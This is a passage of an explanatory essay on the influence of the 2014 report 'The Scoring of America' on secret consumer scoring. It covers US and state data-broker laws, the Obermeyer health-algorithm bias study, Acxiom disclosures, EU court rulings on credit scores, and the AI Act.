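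JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported from the seminar that the industry also claimed scoring brings people into the market. Yu and colleagues had looked at six loans that relied on big data and were marketed as alternatives to payday loans, with annual rates from 134% to about 749%. These loans are weak evidence that new kinds of data bring cheap credit to people without credit files, although short loans always look expensive as an annual rate and some borrowers may have had worse options.

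Norm Magnuson of the Consumer Data Industry Association told the Los Angeles Times that many companies already let people see and correct their data. More than 40 of them appeared on a CFPB web page, but that page listed consumer reporting companies, which the FCRA already covers. His claim also covered only data, and the eBureau files show that a person can receive the data without the score.

Kelley Drye reports that marketing representatives cited the FTC's case against Spokeo as proof that existing law was enough. Yu and colleagues, though critical of the industry, gave this view some support. They argued that the FCRA applies when a company should expect buyers to use its information for eligibility decisions, whatever the disclaimer on its website, and that many data brokers could therefore already fall under the Act. If they were right, part of what Dixon and Gellman described as a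 gap in the law was a lack of enforcement. But more cases like Spokeo's would not have helped people who never received an offer.

Hogan Lovells' *FTC Focuses on Alternative Scoring Products*, another law firm's summary, reports that industry speakers also warned that regulation could make the models less accurate. Rules could do that by banning a useful factor or letting people delete true but unwelcome facts, but correcting false data should make the models more accurate.

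The concern that disclosure helps fraudsters is a stronger objection, and it is a reason not to publish every factor in a fraud score. When a bank declines an honest buyer's card, the buyer needs to know that a score caused the refusal and needs someone to review the case, but has little need for the full list of factors.

Another objection is that the definition puts trivial scores under the same rules as serious ones. Dixon and Gellman partly addressed this by proposing to require notice only when a score affects a significant opportunity. But publication, free access and the registry would apply to every score, including a phone company's churn score. To show people that score safely, the company would have to verify their identities, and might collect more personal data as a result. In 2012 the FTC had suggested a better principle for data brokers, that access should be in proportion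 to how sensitive the data are and how companies use them.

### What the government took up

The White House published its review on May 1, 2014, a month after Dixon and Gellman's report. It cited them in a footnote to its claim that marketing scores "can also in practice be used similarly to regulated credit scores" in ways that affect, for example, people's chances of finding housing, without the protection of the FCRA and ECOA. The claim was firmer than the evidence supported, because Dixon and Gellman had mostly inferred such uses.

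The World Privacy Forum's *Two WPF Reports Cited in White House Big Data Report* said that the White House had echoed the group's view that the FCRA was not sufficient. That is a fair account of the diagnosis, but the White House was much more cautious about remedies. It called for "additional work" on practical ways to give people access to unregulated scores and let them correct or suppress inaccurate information, and for more research on the harm that scores and algorithms do. It did not propose a compulsory registry of scores or a duty to publish their factors.

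The White House came closer to the World Privacy Forum's position on government data. In a 2013 report, the group had praised federal guidance on using commercial databases in a programme to prevent improper payments. The White House suggested similar guidance for more agencies, but this dealt with the quality of the data that agencies buy and fell well short of a ban on secret government scores.

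The FTC followed on May 27 with *Data Brokers* (2014), a study of nine companies. It found that people who did not know they had low marketing scores could do nothing about them, even when the scores led to subprime credit advertisements or worse service. Consumer advocates had made much the same point in reply to Thomas, and it now had the agency's authority behind it.

The FTC asked Congress to consider a central website where data brokers would identify themselves, describe what they do, and offer access and opt-outs. When a company used a broker's data to limit a person's ability to complete a transaction, it would have to name the broker, so that the person could see the data and dispute errors. These proposals resemble Dixon and Gellman's, but the website would have listed brokers rather than scores. The proposals cannot all have come from "The Scoring of America", because the FTC had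 already suggested a central website in 2012, before it ordered the nine companies to hand over information in December of that year.

In September 2014 the FTC held a workshop on big data and discrimination, where Dixon again spoke. In the resulting report, *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?* (2016), the FTC asked companies to consider whether their data represented everyone, whether their models accounted for bias, how accurate their predictions were, and whether relying on them was fair. The report explained how existing law applied and did not call for new legislation.

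The FTC narrowed one of the gaps that had worried Dixon and Gellman. It said that a report prepared for eligibility decisions about particular people is a consumer report even if the seller has removed their names, so a data broker could no longer count on avoiding the FCRA by leaving the names off a report on a lender's applicants. But a neighbourhood score sold only to choose who gets an advertisement was still outside the Act.

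One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, thought the report paid too little attention to competition. She argued that if one company wrongly writes off a group of good customers, another can profit by serving them. That should happen when companies judge people by different data, but it is much less likely when they all buy the same score.

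## How its warnings and proposals fared, 2017 to 2026

"The Scoring of America" had its clearest influence on American law in Vermont. In April 2017 the World Privacy Forum submitted it to the state's legislators, who were considering how to regulate data brokers, and in 2018 the legislature passed the country's first data broker law. Companies that trade in information about Vermonters with whom they have no direct relationship must register every year, disclose whether people can opt out, and report security breaches. They may not acquire the data for fraud, stalking or unlawful discrimination.

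The World Privacy Forum (2023) told the CFPB that Vermont's registry came out of state hearings at which the group had testified. The report's effect is harder to isolate, because legislators heard from many other people and enacted something different from what Dixon and Gellman had proposed. The registry lists companies, not scores, so someone who looks up Acxiom there won't learn about any of the scores it sells.

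California passed its own registry law in 2019. By 2021, 480 companies had registered with one state or the other, according to The Markup's *The little known data broker industry is spending big bucks lobbying Congress* (2021). A common estimate of the number of data brokers was 4,000. Differing definitions of a broker probably explain some of the gap, but a register that relies on companies to report themselves will also miss some of them.

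### The Senate hearing and the petition

On June 11, 2019, Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on data brokers by quoting the report's comparison of consumer scores with the credit scores of the 1950s. No data broker had agreed to testify. Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat, offered a seat at the witness table to any industry lobbyist in the room, and nobody took it, according to the committee's *Data Brokers and the Impact on Financial Data Privacy* (2021).

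Dixon asked Congress to extend the FCRA to unregulated scores that matter in people's lives, starting with credit-like scores for households. Dixon said these scores had been only roughly accurate ten years earlier but could now match a real credit score. Brokers have published little that would let anyone check this claim. Dixon also acknowledged in written answers that the courts had not settled who is responsible when a business turns someone down because of a household score. The loophole was therefore a plausible reading of the law, but untested in court.

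In 2013 Dixon wanted one central place where people could opt out of all data brokers. By 2019 she thought opting out had become much less effective, because a broker that stopped collecting data about someone could infer it instead. By then she put more emphasis on rules about how companies use data.

Her most topical example was the College Board's "adversity score", which described a university applicant's neighbourhood and school. Students could not see it. The College Board dropped the single score that August, after much wider criticism, and promised to show students the information behind it.

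Two weeks after the hearing, the Consumer Education Foundation, a Californian non-profit, asked the FTC to investigate "secret surveillance scores". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Petition requests FTC to investigate secret surveillance scores* (2019) lists four alleged uses: pricing, customer service, fraud prevention, and housing and employment. Job applicants with long commutes received lower marks on one score, according to TechNewsWorld's *Data Brokers’ Secret Scores Can Cripple Consumers*. The foundation also compared prices on Home Depot's website and found that different shoppers saw different prices for paint and light bulbs. Those differences may not come from scoring, since a retailer can also vary prices by location or device.

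The petition's complaint closely resembles Dixon and Gellman's, but that does not show that they inspired it. In July 2024, five years after the petition, the FTC raised some of the same issues when it ordered eight companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices.

### Two studies that tested the warnings

Dixon and Gellman had warned that a score could work against a racial group without using race. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) measured a case of this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital that used a commercial score to pick patients for extra care. The score left out race and used insurance records to predict what each patient would cost. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically.

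At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The disparity arose because the model predicted cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care, so accurate predictions of their costs understated their needs. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, the disparity in illness fell by 84%.

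The study supports the warning, but publishing the score's factors would not have exposed the bias. They were ordinary items from medical bills, which Dixon and Gellman would have called intrinsic to a health score. The score also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Researchers found the bias because they could compare thousands of scores with a separate measure of health. The inspectors that Citron and Pasquale proposed could have made the same comparison.

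In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield checked whether people in more than 90 ready-made advertising audiences from 19 data brokers, such as men in a certain age group or people interested in sport, had the advertised trait. Using the brokers' profiles improved the average chance of finding the right person by between 0% and 77% compared with picking people at random. If 20% of people have a trait, a 77% improvement means that about 35% of the audience has it. In one test, brokers identified men correctly only about 42% of the time.

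Dixon and Gellman were right to worry about accuracy, although the errors found in tests also make it harder to believe that brokers know people as intimately as they advertise. The tests covered profiles that brokers attach to web browsers, which several family members may share, so a score built from names, addresses and purchases could be more accurate.

### What Acxiom's files contained

In 2014 eBureau sent Yu and colleagues' volunteers nine fields of data and withheld the score. By 2026 new state privacy laws allowed people to see much more. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, asked volunteers to request their files from the largest data brokers. It received more than 100 files and shared them with the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup. The journalists focused on Acxiom, partly because its responses were the most detailed.

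The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) reports that Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Many were trivial, such as the likelihood, on a scale of 1 to 100, that someone was in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. Others estimated a person's alcohol use and body mass index, or the chances that they were short of food, would get a mammogram or could pay their medical expenses. Acxiom also assigned a "lifetime value score" and a label for profit margin, which The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here's what's in them* (2026) describes as measures of what a customer is worth to a company. These are consumer scores in Dixon and Gellman's sense, and the people they described could now read them.

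Much of the content was wrong. One file gave six different guesses at a person's age. Tracey Reed, a non-profit worker in Oregon, received 58 pages and said that much of the information was incorrect. Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog found mistakes about his ethnicity and finances in files that ran to hundreds of pages. These cases don't show how often Acxiom is wrong, because volunteers for a privacy project are not a random sample and nobody has published an error rate for the files.

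The list of buyers was the most important discovery. Minnesota and Oregon require companies to name the businesses they sell personal data to, and the files listed more than 100, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, and the drug company Janssen. At the Senate hearing in 2013, Experian had refused to name such buyers.

A company's name on the list is good evidence that it bought data about that person, but not of how it used the data. A bank may have used Acxiom's predictions only to decide whom to send a credit card offer, and Consumer Reports itself uses brokers' data to find likely members. The files do not prove Dixon and Gellman's most serious suspicion, that marketing scores are used in decisions about loans and insurance, but it is easier to investigate now that the buyers are known.

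### The proposals and the law in December 2026

| Proposal | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No general federal right to see consumer scores; some states give access to inferences | General right to see one's personal data |
| Notice and explanation | Federal rules for credit reports and loan refusals; wider rules in California and Colorado from January 2027 | Right to an explanation of significant automated decisions |
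| Registry | State registers of data brokers, none of scores | Public database of high-risk AI systems planned |
| Anti-discrimination duty | Existing civil rights law; no general duty to test scores | Bias checks for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Limits on government scoring | Federal guidance on high-impact AI, but no general transparency law | Ban on social scoring since February 2025 |

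The United States came closest to adopting the report's central proposal in December 2024, when the CFPB proposed to treat companies that sell data on people's income, credit history, credit scores or debt payments as consumer reporting agencies, however the buyer meant to use the data. Advocates had asked for something similar. Wu (2023), in *NCLC Comments to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers*, complained that all three big credit bureaus sold financial data that they considered outside the FCRA, and that Experian drew some of it from its main credit database.

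The proposal would have let people see their data and dispute errors, as they can with a credit bureau, according to Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule that would have prevented data brokers from selling*. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, under a new administration. An executive order that April had directed federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects, the kind of case that would usually arise from a biased score that doesn't use race.

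California went further than any other state. Its registry listed more than 500 data brokers in March 2026, and about 110 of them admitted to collecting precise locations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026). Since January 2026, residents have been able to send all registered brokers a single deletion request through a state website, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August. This is roughly the central opt-out that Dixon asked for in 2013. It is much better than contacting each company separately, because dozens of brokers had used code that kept their opt-out pages out of Google's results. Four removed the code after an inquiry by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, but a fifth, Findem, had not, Fox News reported.

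Deletion is a limited remedy for secret scores because it neither reveals how anyone used the data nor reaches data that the FCRA covers. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, deal with use more directly. They give people notice, some rights to opt out, and an explanation when a business uses software to make decisions about loans, housing, jobs, education or health care. But they apply only when the software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. A lender whose staff genuinely review each score and an advertiser choosing who sees an offer can both fall outside the rules.

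Colorado's experience suggests that a broader duty is hard to pass and keep. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make important decisions. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that keeps the notice and explanation requirements but drops the duty of care.

### Two European rulings on secret scores

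The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with secret scores more directly than any American legislature. Its rulings interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a computer may make a decision alone that significantly affects a person only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

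In the first case, a bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after getting a poor report from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about OQ.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the bank had made a decision about OQ. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. Under SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, had not made the decision.

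The ruling undercuts Experian's 2013 argument to the Senate that a scoring company merely supplies information. It does not outlaw credit scores, and how strongly a lender must rely on one for the rule to apply is still open to dispute. The rule may not apply when a loan officer weighs the score against an applicant's payslips, but it does when the officer approves whatever the score recommends.

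In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for about €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK a poor risk in an automated assessment. The details the bureau then gave CK suggested good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. Dixon and Gellman had used the same kind of refusal as an example in 2014.

In February 2025 the court ruled that, to give a meaningful explanation, a company must describe in plain terms the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a formula the person cannot understand or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

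In the invented scorecard at the start, for example, Applicant B scored 105 points but needed 120. B had used 85% of the credit limit, which earned 15 points. Using less than 70% would have earned 40 points and raised the total to 130. B would learn more from "You would have been approved if you had used less than 70% of your limit" than from a list of factors, and most people would learn more from it than from the formula.

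It also discloses less than the full set of weights. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A government cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority.

This is closer to Citron and Pasquale's plan than to Dixon and Gellman's rule of publishing factors without weights. The similarity isn't evidence of American influence, though, because European law had restricted automated decisions since 1995. In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score based on 12 published criteria, whose points people can add up themselves. It had promised more openness before the court ruled, so the ruling was at most part of the reason for the change.

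The EU's AI Act bans companies and governments from social scoring that treats people badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to what they did. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of an insurer that uses unrelated bank spending data to price life insurance. This is close to Dixon and Gellman's objection to extrinsic data. The Act also classes credit scoring as high-risk, with duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, but exempts the detection of financial fraud. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

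### From consumer scores to AI

Dixon, who had just helped write the AI guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, told the Senate in 2019 that predictive analytics were "otherwise known as AI and machine learning". In its 2023 comments to the CFPB, the World Privacy Forum called "The Scoring of America" the first report on predictive analytics to examine data brokers in relation to AI and machine learning. That description fits some of the scores the report lists, such as FICO's Falcon, which had used neural networks since the 1990s. It overstates the role of AI in the rest, many of which used conventional statistics.

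According to a footnote in the same comments, privacy and AI specialists were starting to agree that the Fair Information Practices, the report's own standard, would not be enough for AI-driven systems and would need additions.

In December 2023 Kate Kaye and Dixon published *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report. They reviewed 18 tools, such as checklists, guidance and software for testing models, that governments and international bodies had produced for governing AI. They found that seven of the tools mentioned or recommended methods that researchers had shown to be unreliable or that did not suit the purpose.

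Kaye and Dixon objected to tools that took the four-fifths rule from American employment law and used it as a general test of fairness. The rule is a rough guideline for hiring that treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, the ratio is 76%, which calls for a closer look. Kaye and Dixon also criticised tools that recommended SHAP and LIME, two methods of estimating how much each factor contributed to a model's output, because the estimates can mislead.

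That criticism is relevant to Dixon's earlier work. In 2014 she and Gellman asked companies for explanations and proof of non-discrimination, but said little about how to judge either. By 2023 governments were recommending explanations and tests for discrimination, and the quality of the methods had become the problem.

*The Scoring of America* anticipated several questions that are now part of AI policy: what a company owes people when it infers facts they never disclosed, how a model can discriminate without data on race, how an error in one model passes into another, and whether trade secrecy should outweigh a person's right to know. It did not foresee models whose makers cannot tell exactly which facts produced a result, or the use of personal data to train systems that write text. California's registry now lists brokers that sell to generative AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's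 *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

Dixon and Gellman also assumed that someone builds a score, gives it a name and sells it. A landlord can now give a rental application to a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether to accept it. The chatbot may use no number or fixed list of factors, and there may be no scoring product to put in a registry. The European court's test could still apply if the landlord simply followed the chatbot's answer, but the chatbot's explanation might not describe what produced that answer.
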